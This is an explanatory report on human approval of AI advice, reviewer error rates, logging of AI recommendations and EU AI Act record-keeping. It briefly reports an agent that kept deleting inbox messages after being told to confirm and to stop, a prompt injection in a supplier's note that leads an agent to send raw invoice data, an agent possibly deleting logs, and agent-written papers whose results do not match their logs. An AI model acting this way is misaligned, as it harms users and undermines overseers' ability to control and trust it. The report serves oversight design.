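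The confirmation step has to be part of the software that makes the change. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) says that an approval should apply only to the exact action the reviewer saw, with a new check if any detail changes. Approval for one folder would then not cover the whole file store.

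The second administrator also needs facts that don't come from the assistant. The backup error message may include the name of the folder the software couldn't read, and running the backup with access to only that folder would show whether the narrower fix works.

Finally, somebody should report bad advice even if it did no harm, so that the security team can find the cause and warn others. The flag button OWASP suggests would make this easy. In their October practices, NIST, NSA and CISA also call for clear criteria for incidents and near-misses, which would help staff decide what to report. Reporting can work even when most people miss the problem. If 20 administrators receive the same bad advice and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is an 88% chance that at least one will.

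### How often reviewers catch mistakes

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an AI agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into report.csv, and the agent asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

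| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

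Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Yan studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, for example by reading the user's private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones.

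Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. After statistical adjustment, they blocked about 20 percentage points less. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone. Still, it shows that a rule requiring approval can postpone the hard decision, and the reviewer may then just approve the action.

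Human approval stopped few dangerous commands in a test of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks and approved the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve.

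An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison, an independent commentator, points out that it let the other 11% through. Human review would have added little in this study, because testers refused only six commands that the automatic check allowed. But Anthropic was using the study to justify making the automatic check its default. The testers also had less reason to be careful, because they weren't working on their own projects. The check examines only an agent's commands, so it would not detect a permission change that an employee makes by hand.

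The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues did better than Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. Frequent errors keep people suspicious, which may partly explain the difference. The tasks and participants also differed, so this explanation is uncertain. If it is right, reviewers at work will probably perform more like Anthropic's testers, because most requests they see are harmless.

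Many users stop reviewing what agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompts didn't explain what a command would do.

Experts also miss errors when the output is a judgement rather than a command. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

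An approval in a log is weak evidence of a careful review. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, Cristina Chiorsac argues that it is much easier to record that a person approved a decision than to show that the person had enough context, understanding, authority and opportunity to judge it.

### Do explanations help?

An assistant could explain its advice so that the reviewer can judge it, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. They had no measurable effect on how often people overrode wrong advice (40.0% without an explanation, 37.7% with one).

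*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people did better on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, when they saw the AI's explanation as well as its answer. When the AI was wrong, 47.5% of people who saw its explanation recovered from the error, compared with 27.5% of those who saw only its answer. Explanations also raised agreement with correct answers from 62.5% to 89.2%.

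A likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to find a flaw in the reasoning, whereas the administrator's problem doesn't. An explanation of why the backup account needs full access can be logical and still rest on an outdated page.

Sources may help more in such cases. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier research in which explanations increased reliance on AI answers, while sources helped people reject wrong ones. But if the wiki page has no date, opening it will only confirm that the assistant summarised it correctly, so the error message would still be a better check.

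### When both approvers ask the same assistant

Dual approval works because a second person can catch what the first one missed. Suppose a company's AI assistant makes 1,000 harmful recommendations, and each of two approvers, working alone, would wrongly approve 200. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second approver will also approve 20% of the first's 200 mistakes, so 40 harmful recommendations get through.

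Now suppose both approvers ask the same assistant whether each change is safe. For 100 harmful changes, it gives both the same convincing but false reason to approve, and they do. Among the other 900, each approver makes 100 mistakes independently, and both approve the same change about 11 times. Each person still approves 200 harmful changes, but about 111 now get through instead of 40. If the assistant causes all their mistakes, all 200 get through, as many as with a single approver.

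In general, let *p* be the probability that each approver fails, and *s* the probability that both fail for a shared reason. The probability that a harmful change gets through is then:

*s* + (*p* − *s*)² / (1 − *s*)

The probability that both approvers wrongly approve a harmful change is *p*² if they share no failures and *p* if all their failures are shared, where *p* is each approver's error rate. This invented example holds *p* constant, but a persuasive assistant might also raise it, letting even more harmful changes through.

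The second approver could use a different assistant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, but together the systems caught 93, so they did not all miss the same ones. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would probably also increase with more systems.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information from a paper. Advice to open the whole file store has a similar flaw if it doesn't mention the narrower fix. Two different assistants could also agree because both read the same outdated wiki page. It is safer for the second approver to read the error message and form a view before asking any assistant.

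### What training can achieve

Companies have much more experience training employees to resist phishing than to resist bad AI advice. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports on a year of simulated phishing emails, with immediate feedback for employees who fell for them. The attacks' success rate dropped from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August, then averaged 4.2% in the last quarter. The study could not entirely rule out other causes, but a reduction of about half would be worthwhile.

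Even so, at least 35.5% of employees fell for at least one attempt. Small failure rates add up over repeated tests, so someone with a 4% chance of failing each test has a 39% chance of failing at least one of 12, if the tests are independent. Employees who consult an assistant 20 times a day receive advice far more often than they would face such tests, although most of it will be harmless.

Phishing is also easier to teach than the influence of approved AI tools. Employees usually lose nothing by ignoring a strange email, but if they ignore an approved assistant, they lose its help. Zeltser argues that people can't stay sceptical of a tool they use all day, and that "be careful with AI" will fail for the same reason as "be suspicious of links". Staff need to know what to do in particular situations.

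Specific instructions may not always work best. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2017 experiment in which mindfulness training reduced susceptibility to phishing more than additional training in rules did. A company could combine the two approaches by teaching administrators to pause just before they widen access and check one fact in a source other than the assistant.

The best time to teach this may be when people first get the tool. During onboarding periods in the phishing study, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about 25% of the successful attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that early experience with an automated system strongly shapes how people use it later.

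Exercises can then test the whole response. Zeltser recommends adding AI scenarios to red-team tests and tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined incident. In the backup case, testers could plant the bad recommendation in a copy of the company's systems. They would measure how many administrators reported it, how quickly the security team warned the others, and whether the second approver stopped the change. Zeltser would reward reporting rather than punish people who fell for the advice, because people who expect punishment have a reason to keep quiet.

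### What CISA and its partners recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance on AI agents, which CISA (2026) and the other partner agencies released with it on 1 May, treats human approval as an important control where an action has a high impact or is hard to reverse. Its main recommendations are:

- The system's designers or operators decide when an action needs human approval, and do not leave that decision to the agent.
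- An agent cannot carry out a high-impact action without prior approval.
- A person reviews actions where mistakes are costly, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records.
- Any request to delete logs waits until a person has reviewed and approved it.

The agencies recommend approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, and by a human as well when they are high. They also advise organisations to check critical parts of an agent's output against multiple sources and to test whether an agent can bypass human approval.

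This is sound advice for agents that act, but the approval rules don't apply when an employee makes the change by hand. An organisation could extend them by requiring the same approval whether an agent or an employee requests the action. The list on human approval covers when to ask a person but not how to keep that person attentive, which the experiments suggest is the harder problem. Approval by several agents has the same weakness as approval by two people who use the same assistant, since agents that share a model or a source may repeat its mistakes.

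### Choosing what to confirm

If a company's staff make 2,000 permission changes a month and a second person spends five minutes reviewing each one, the reviews take about 167 hours. Reviewing only the 100 riskiest changes would take about eight. Waiting for an approver may be a bigger problem than the time spent on reviews. While the administrator waits for an answer about the backup, the company may have no recent copy of its files.

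*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a way to estimate when checking is worthwhile and tests it on an AI reviewer rather than on people. In its example, a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error leads to 600 minutes of lost time. If the check always finds the error, checking saves time when more than 4.5% (27/600) of drafts contain one. If reviewers catch only 44% of errors, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, the threshold rises to about 10%. With the same reviewers, it falls to about 0.1% if a missed error leads to 1,000 hours of lost time instead of ten.

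False alarms are another reason to keep the list short. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations are harmful, reviewers as accurate as the *EduPanel* experts would object to about four of the harmful ones and 99 of the harmless ones. Colleagues would soon resent the reviewers, and the reviewers might become too willing to approve recommendations. People seem to take some requests more seriously than others. Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of the agent's plans. This is only suggestive, because plans give people more to disagree with.

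*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to sort an agent's actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. The system blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a human. The same method would work for employees' permission changes. A company could block service accounts from reaching the whole file store, automatically allow access to one ordinary folder for a day, and require a second approver for anything in between. The block would stop an employee from following the bad backup advice even if nobody noticed it was bad.

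A change can be easy to undo even if its effects are hard to reverse. An administrator can withdraw a permission in seconds, but people may already have read the files it exposed. Permission changes that expose sensitive data therefore belong in the same category as large payments and deletions.

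## What should a record of an AI recommendation contain?

If an administrator follows an assistant's bad advice and no control stops the change, investigators have only the evidence the organisation was already keeping. Saul (2025), who manages the team that helps Amazon Web Services customers respond to security incidents, warns in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that evidence nobody collected before the incident "does not exist". Saul recommends matching each log to a question an investigator would ask. When an administrator has opened the entire file store to a backup account, the main questions are what the assistant recommended and why, whether the administrator acted on the advice, and who else received it.

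### Four levels of logging

An organisation can log its AI tools at four levels, which answer different questions.

| Level | What the organisation keeps | What an investigator can learn in the backup case |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | Who used the assistant, and when | The administrator used it 12 minutes before the change |
| Conversation | The text of questions and answers | The assistant recommended access to the entire file store |
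| Tool calls | The assistant's searches and commands, with their results | The assistant read an outdated wiki page and changed nothing itself |
| Recommendation | Each piece of consequential advice, linked to the employee's response and action | The administrator accepted the advice and made the change, and 13 colleagues received the same advice |

An investigator who already suspects the assistant can read its advice in conversation logs, but has to guess which of the administrator's changes followed from it. Tool-call logs help explain why the advice was bad, but *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that they mainly help developers reproduce failures, and that one may show that an agent sent a message but not which user's request authorised it.

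In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that a record can settle a question of fact only if it classifies events in the question's terms and stores the relation between them. In one example, an AI agent reads confidential files about a company deal, and another agent at the same firm sends a message to the trading desk. Both actions are permitted, but it would be a violation if information from the files reached the desk. A list of the two actions doesn't show whether it did, and collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't either.

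Complete logs of the assistant's answers and the permission changes would have the same gap. Janssen supports the argument with worked cases and has designed an experiment with expert panels, but has not reported results.

### What current tools record

Microsoft automatically logs each use of Copilot. An entry lists the user, the time, the application Copilot ran in, and the model's name and version. It also lists the files, emails and sites that Copilot read, and flags any in which Microsoft's software detected an injection attack. If the outdated wiki page was in SharePoint, Microsoft's document system, an investigator could find it from the log entry.

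The audit log entry contains identifiers for the question and the answer but not their text. For agents built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft states that the audit log holds only an identifier for the transcript, and that a separate product "attempts to retrieve the chat text". An investigator with only the audit log could therefore learn which page the assistant read but not what it recommended.

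The common properties Microsoft lists for these entries don't show whether the employee followed the answer. For AI applications from other suppliers, Microsoft charges by the number of records and keeps them for 180 days.

Companies that build their own assistants can use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for data that software produces about its own operation. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has fields for the conversation, the model requested, the model that answered, the documents retrieved, and each tool call with its arguments and result. Recording the chat history is optional under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which warns that messages are likely to contain sensitive information. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* describes a way to store questions and answers separately from the other data, which would let a company restrict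 who can read them.

The AI company TinyFish points out that the standard has no field for a human's approval of an action and no way to link an approval to the action it authorised. A company can add such fields itself. *Traccia* (2026) describes a platform that attaches the reviewer's identity, decision and comments to OpenTelemetry data.

Sampling, or keeping only a fraction of the data, is a less obvious problem. Engineers looking for slow software can often work from a sample because a slowdown recurs. Kovrr, a cyber-risk company, notes that an influential Google system kept one trace in 1,024. At that rate, a company whose assistant gave 100 harmful recommendations would have about a 9% chance of keeping a record of at least one. The company therefore has to turn sampling off for any advice it may need to investigate.

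OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines hooks, points at which an agent platform lets other software inspect the agent's actions and enforce rules. According to 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents*, hooks occur when an agent receives input, calls a tool, moves from planning to execution, stores a memory, runs code or starts another agent. The software then allows, denies or modifies the action. A separate layer of the standard extends OpenTelemetry and a common format for security events.

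These hooks would produce a good record of how an agent reached its answer. But the announcement lists no hook for an employee reading the answer or acting on it elsewhere, and "modify" refers to a change made by the policy software. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a different project with the same initials, records every human approval, according to Arize AI, a monitoring company that supports it. That would include an administrator who clicks "allow" on an agent's command, but not one who makes the same change by hand.

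### The fields of a linked record

Logging each recommendation requires fields that most of these tools already have, plus a few that they lack. The table lists a minimum set, with invented entries for the backup case.

| Field | What to store | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation identifier | A unique code, with the time the answer appeared | REC-8203, 3 June, 14:20 |
| Model and version | The exact version that answered | Assistant model, build 0517 |
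| Sources read | The question, standing instructions, saved notes and documents, each with its version | The administrator's question; wiki page 212, version 7 |
| Text shown | The complete answer as the employee saw it | "Give the backup account read access to the entire file store" |
| Proposed action | The advice in a fixed, searchable form | Grant read access to all files |
| User | The person who received the answer | admin-17 |
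| Response | Accepted, changed, rejected or none recorded | Accepted |
| Approver | Anyone else who approved the action | None required |
| Resulting action | The identifier of the change, payment or code | CHG-4471 |

The record should identify the version of each source, because somebody may correct the wiki page before the investigation starts. OpenTelemetry's minimum entry for a retrieved document is an identifier and a relevance score, and the identifier would lead the investigator to the corrected page. The record should also specify the model's version, because a general product name can cover several dated versions. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) therefore proposes separate fields for the model that a user requested and the model that answered.

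A record should contain the full text, not only a summary. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a summary of an agent's work can hide its errors, while a list of steps detailed enough to expose them is too long for people to check. An organisation can keep the full text and show investigators the short fields first.

A record of the employee's response can use the three categories from *Kolab* (2026), a benchmark of people working with AI agents: adopting the output unchanged, modifying it in any way, and rejecting or bypassing it. Bypassing includes ignoring the output, but software often can't tell whether an employee ignored the output or copied it into another program. Adding a fourth value, "none recorded", avoids counting a missing response as a rejection.

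Real systems can omit even a field as simple as the user. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) reports on a company that could diagnose errors in detail after it set up tracing for its AI features. The company's records identified the customer organisation but not the individual user.

The person's response and the resulting action need separate fields because a decision may not take effect. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a spacecraft controller who selects "Reject" while the software submits the command anyway. A log that stored only the click would wrongly show that the controller had stopped the command.

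The hardest field to fill is the proposed action, because a person or a program has to reduce a paragraph of advice to a short statement such as "grant read access to all files". The assistant could do this, but a model that gives misleading advice might also label it misleadingly. A separate program would be safer, although it would make mistakes too. If it missed 5% of recommendations about access, a company with 1,000 of them a month would fail to record 50 each month.

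### One permission change, with and without the link

The access-management software's ordinary audit record of the change might look like this:

```
2026-06-03 14:32  server=access-01  user=admin-17  action=grant_read
account=backup  target=all-files  result=success  change=CHG-4471
```

The linked version has one more entry:

```
2026-06-03 14:32  server=access-01  user=admin-17  action=grant_read
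account=backup  target=all-files  result=success  change=CHG-4471
recommendation=REC-8203
```

An investigator who starts from the exposed files can now follow REC-8203 to the assistant's answer and the wiki page behind it. The recommendation record also contains CHG-4471, so an investigator who starts from the bad advice can find the change.

Once the team knows that page 212 was outdated, it can look for everyone who received the same advice. Searching for identical text would miss people, because the assistant words its answers differently each time. A database query can search for the proposed action and the source instead:

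```sql
SELECT r.user_id, r.shown_at, r.response, r.change_id
FROM recommendations AS r
JOIN sources AS s ON s.recommendation_id = r.recommendation_id
WHERE r.action = 'grant_read'
  AND r.target = 'all-files'
  AND s.document = 'wiki-212'
  AND s.version = '7';
```

Suppose the query returns 14 people. Nine accepted the advice and have a change identifier in their records, three rejected it, and two have no recorded response. The team can review the nine changes immediately and call the two people whose responses are missing. If the fault turned out to be in the model, the team could query by model version instead of by wiki page.

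### Recording the whole exchange

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a broader record. It argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns between people and AI systems, which a log of inputs, outputs and errors doesn't capture. Its schema covers:

- changes in who has the authority to decide;
- the role the organisation gave the system, compared with the role it played in practice;
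- the points at which a person oversees the work;
- grounding signals, which indicate whether the person and the system share an understanding of the task;
- repair episodes, in which they correct a misunderstanding;
- who owned the final decision.

*The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (2026) gives practical examples of grounding and repair. Teams ask a system to restate its assumptions, and they create explicit ways to revise or reverse its work. In the backup case, the assistant could provide useful grounding by stating that it assumed the backup needed every folder. The nine fields would preserve that statement in the text shown, but none would mark it as the point where the administrator could have caught the mistake.

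The paper illustrates its schema with an invented hiring workflow and a real dispute, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Hiring is a good setting for comparing roles. For example, a company might tell recruiters that its AI tool only sorts applications. If the tool ranks 200 applicants and the recruiter opens only the top ten, the tool has in effect rejected 190 people, though no log contains a rejection. Over time, the nine fields can similarly reveal, for example, that administrators accept 990 of 1,000 recommendations unchanged, in which case the assistant may be making decisions that the company thinks its administrators make.

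In the Air Canada case, the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that a customer could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket, although the airline's website said otherwise. Moffatt bought tickets, kept a screenshot of the answer and won compensation from a Canadian tribunal in 2024. A record of the exchange could also have included his later attempt to correct the problem by complaining to the airline, which came too late to affect the purchase. Because Moffatt was a customer, the case is only a partial guide to advice given to employees.

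The broader schema would help a company study how people and an assistant work together, but someone would have to judge what counts as a misunderstanding or a change of authority. For a security investigation, the identifiers for the recommendation and the resulting action are more urgent. Even if a record names the administrator as the owner of the decision, an investigator can't trace it to CHG-4471 unless it includes that number.

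### Making the link

The simplest way to link records of AI advice across systems is to use a shared identifier. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) describes how AI software, policy engines and monitoring systems each keep their own logs, none of which shows how a decision came about. *The Audit Trail Mismatch* (2026) suggests creating one transaction identifier when the user makes a request and having every system write it into its log. A company using Copilot might not need to create its own identifiers, because Microsoft's audit entries can include conversation and message identifiers.

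A support ticket can also connect the records. The administrator opens a ticket for the failed backup, starts the assistant from that ticket and cites its number when changing the permission. The ticket exists before either the advice or the change, which is useful because, as Kainan and Hershman of the software company JFrog point out, the identifier of the outcome often doesn't exist when an AI session begins. But a ticket may cover a dozen answers and several changes, so it narrows the search without matching one answer to one action.

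A change request provides a more exact link because it describes a single action. The administrator attaches the recommendation to the request, the approver reads both, and the software records the approver's name. Kainan and Hershman propose something similar for code. When a programmer commits a change, software signs a statement that identifies the AI sessions behind it, the person accountable and any reviewers. A later checkpoint blocks the release of code without that statement. *TRACE*, a proposal for recording AI-assisted research, points out that Git, the standard tool for tracking code, records who committed the code but not who had the idea. The signed statement addresses this gap. Kainan and Hershman report no results from using their design.

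When an AI tool makes a change itself, its credential can help link the change to the conversation that led to it. In *The Reasoning Revolution*, Seifried (2025), an executive at the Cloud Security Alliance, describes being asked about a two-month-old entry in Airtable, an online database. Seifried did not remember creating it. Airtable's audit log showed that the entry had come through a credential reserved for AI tools, so Seifried searched saved AI conversations for the entry's text and found the original request at once. If Seifried had typed the entry by hand on the tool's advice, the log would not have shown that AI was involved.

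### Where the link breaks

When an administrator copies a command from the assistant into another program, the identifier isn't copied with it. Janssen lists "human transfer between screens" among the information flows that a record misses unless someone has set up a way to capture them. Searching the assistant's history for the exact command may recover the link, as it did for Seifried, but only if the administrator didn't edit the command.

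At West Midlands Police, an intelligence manager briefed Copilot's output to a meeting of senior officers. People who act on a spoken briefing like this have no identifier to enter in a record, and they may not know that an AI tool was involved. Naming the source in the minutes would help, but someone has to know the source and mention it.

An employee who asks a chatbot on a private phone leaves no record in the company's logs. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) recommends supplementing workflow records with evidence from employees, because official figures may miss unofficial use. In an investigation, that means asking the administrator directly about such use.

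Matching an AI recommendation to an employee's action by time becomes less reliable the longer the employee waits to act. The University of Washington's *SyFI TraceLab* measured how long people took to send their next message after a coding agent had finished responding. The median was about 86 seconds, but 10% took more than about 15 minutes and 1% took more than about 11 hours. To match 99% of such follow-ups by time, a company would need a window of about 11 hours, so an answer given to an administrator at 9 a.m. would match every change they made that day. These figures cover only messages to the same agent, and actions in another system could take longer.

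Some of these gaps are easier to find by starting with the access-management logs. After the query has identified 14 people, the team can search those logs for every recent grant of access to the entire file store, whether or not it has a recommendation identifier. The team can then ask the people who made any unexplained grants about them.

### Protecting the record against alteration

The person with the strongest reason to alter the record may be able to do so. For example, an administrator who opened the file store by mistake may also run the server that holds the logs. An AI agent with broad access could also delete evidence. A different team should therefore control the log storage, and neither the administrator nor the assistant should be able to edit the logs.

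Cryptography can make tampering visible. In a hash chain, each record's digital fingerprint, or hash, also depends on the one before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *r*ₙ is the *n*th record, *h*ₙ is its fingerprint and H is the function that computes fingerprints. If someone changes record 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any fingerprint after it. The person could recalculate all of these fingerprints, so the logging system also signs each one with a secret key. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* recommends keeping that key where the agent can't access it.

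A chain also reveals a record missing from the middle, but if someone deleted the most recent records, the shorter chain would still look valid. Sending the latest fingerprint to a separate system every few minutes limits how many records someone can delete unnoticed.

Editing a signed record breaks its signature, so the system can't fill in the nine fields of a single record as events happen. It has to write one entry when the assistant gives the advice, another when the administrator responds and a third when the permission changes, all with the identifier REC-8203. This also preserves the order of events. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft specification for verifiable records of agent conversations, could eventually give suppliers a common format for part of these records.

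Kainan and Hershman explain that a valid signature shows who signed a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is complete or true. If the labelling program wrote "grant access to one folder" when the assistant had recommended access to the entire file store, the signature would still be valid.

### Cause and stated reasons

Even a complete and accurate record shows only that the administrator received the advice and later made the matching change, not that the advice changed the decision. It can still rule out some explanations, such as that the advice caused a change the administrator had already made.

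The assistant's own explanation needs similar caution. Seifried argues that saved AI conversations finally explain why something happened, because they contain both the user's request and the model's written reasoning. The request is good evidence of what Seifried wanted, but the reasoning is weaker evidence because it may not reflect what drove the model's choice.

A model's account of its work can also conflict with the log. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) cites a study of research papers written by AI agents, most of which reported results that did not trace back to the logs of the work. An investigator can likewise check an assistant's explanation against its log. If the assistant says it relied on wiki page 212 but the tool-call log shows it never opened the page, the explanation is false.

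If the assistant did open the page, the investigator can test whether the page affected the advice by rerunning the same model version on the stored question, instructions and documents, with and without the page. If the assistant recommends opening the entire file store in 90 of 100 runs with the page and 5 of 100 without it, the page probably explains most of the bad advice, whatever reason the assistant gave. The investigator should run this test soon after the incident, because the supplier may stop offering that model version.

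## Do any laws require records of AI recommendations?

Organisations that store an AI assistant's advice, the employee's response and the resulting change under one identifier usually do so by choice. The European Union's AI Act will require logs from some AI systems, and US rules require parts of the same record for doctors' software, investment advisers, banks and employers. None of these rules clearly requires the whole record for an ordinary workplace assistant.

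### Logs, retention and oversight in the AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or places it on the market, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work. In the backup example, the assistant's supplier is the provider and the administrator's employer is the deployer. The Act's record-keeping duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk.

Article 12 requires those systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must capture events relevant to three purposes:

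- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market;
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use.

The Act doesn't list the events to log for most systems. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, says the choice of events should be based on the risk assessment and the system's intended purpose. It suggests checking whether existing logs would reveal each identified risk, and weighing the costs and benefits before adding new ones.

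Articles 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to keep the logs those systems generate automatically. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The duty covers only logs under their own control, so an employer may have no logs to keep if its supplier hosts the assistant.

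Six months is also slightly longer than the 180 days for which Microsoft keeps audit entries for other suppliers' AI applications. An entry made on 3 June would expire on 30 November, three days before six months had passed.

Article 14 covers human oversight. As VDE summarises it, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stop it, and disregard, override or reverse what it produces. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal effect of the Act's explicit mention of automation bias, which is unusual for a statute. But a person can have the power to override a recommendation without any record of whether they used it.

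None of these duties applies yet. They are currently due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law's text says that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance harder than expected (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

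### A hiring assistant and an IT-support assistant

Annex III covers eight areas, including employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, but only specific uses within each are high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, describe the list of uses as exhaustive. An AI system with a listed use can still be exempt if it performs only a narrow task, such as a procedural or preparatory one, and does not profile people.

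The table applies these rules to tools an employer might approve. An asterisk marks an inference from the rules rather than an example in the sources.

| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that scores and ranks job applicants | Yes | It influences who gets hired |
| Assistant that writes a job description from a recruiter's own list of tasks and skills | No | It performs a narrow procedural task |
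| Checker that flags discriminatory words in job advertisements | No | It does not assess candidates* |
| Assistant that compares suppliers' bids | Usually no | It evaluates proposals, not people |
| Coding assistant for an online shop | No* | No listed use covers it |
| IT-support assistant that advises on permissions | Usually no* | Helping users is not a safety function |

The wording checker example comes from *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, a summary for employers by the law firm Faegre Drinker. The firm adds that employers should still consider whether an exempt tool could affect fairness or discrimination.

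Under the European Commission's guidelines, a hiring tool counts as high-risk if it "appreciably influences the decision-making process", for instance by drawing up a shortlist, even if it doesn't decide who gets the job. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool flags applicants as high-risk after a background check. The tool is itself classified as high-risk, even though a person formally reviews each file, because the flag heavily influences who advances.

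This is a better account of how advice works than most security frameworks offer. But it protects the applicant, and the Act has no equivalent for a company when an administrator exposes its files. Annex III also wouldn't normally cover a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier on an assistant's recommendation, because the assistant evaluated a company's offer.

Critical infrastructure is the most likely exception for IT advice. If the administrator works for an operator of critical digital infrastructure, the Act treats an AI system as high-risk when it serves as a safety component. The Digital Omnibus narrowed that term, so a system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union excludes systems meant solely for user assistance, efficiency,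 automation or convenience, a description that fits most IT-support assistants well.

Employees can use general assistants for almost anything, including tasks the EU AI Act treats as high-risk. If a recruiter asks Copilot to rank 200 applicants, the employer may have turned a general tool into a high-risk one. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) advises that the employer may then take on the provider's obligations under Article 25. These include ensuring that the system can keep logs, as Article 12 requires, even though the employer didn't build the product and may not be able to change it. An employer can avoid this by forbidding such uses, but it would need usage records to know whether recruiters complied.

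The AI literacy duty in Article 4 does cover the IT-support assistant, because it applies to all providers and deployers whatever the system's risk level. Article 4 originally required them to ensure that staff had enough AI literacy, but the Digital Omnibus softened this to taking measures that support its development. A company could use AI literacy training to teach administrators to check the assistant's advice about permissions, but Article 4 doesn't require a record of that advice.

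### Does Article 12 cover what the employee did?

Suppose a hiring assistant ranks 200 applicants and a recruiter invites ten to interview. The ranking is plainly an event in the AI system, but it is less clear whether Article 12 requires a record of the recruiter's choice.

There is a good argument that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs to show when users depart from an AI recommendation. Deployers must monitor how a high-risk system operates, and Article 12 says the logs must support this. An employer that uses AI to rank job candidates needs to know how often recruiters depart from the ranking to tell whether the system is advising them or in effect making the decision. If the provider's risk assessment lists overreliance as a cause of discrimination, the provider also needs to log some event that would reveal it. The appliedAI Institute's guide includes "user changes" and "user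 actions" in what to record.

The wording of Article 12 of the EU AI Act suggests that the required logs need not show what people do with a system's recommendations. The article's stated aim is the traceability of "the functioning of a high-risk AI system", and Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs that the system generates automatically. If a recruiter reads an AI assistant's ranking of candidates and then telephones ten of them, the assistant can't log the calls.

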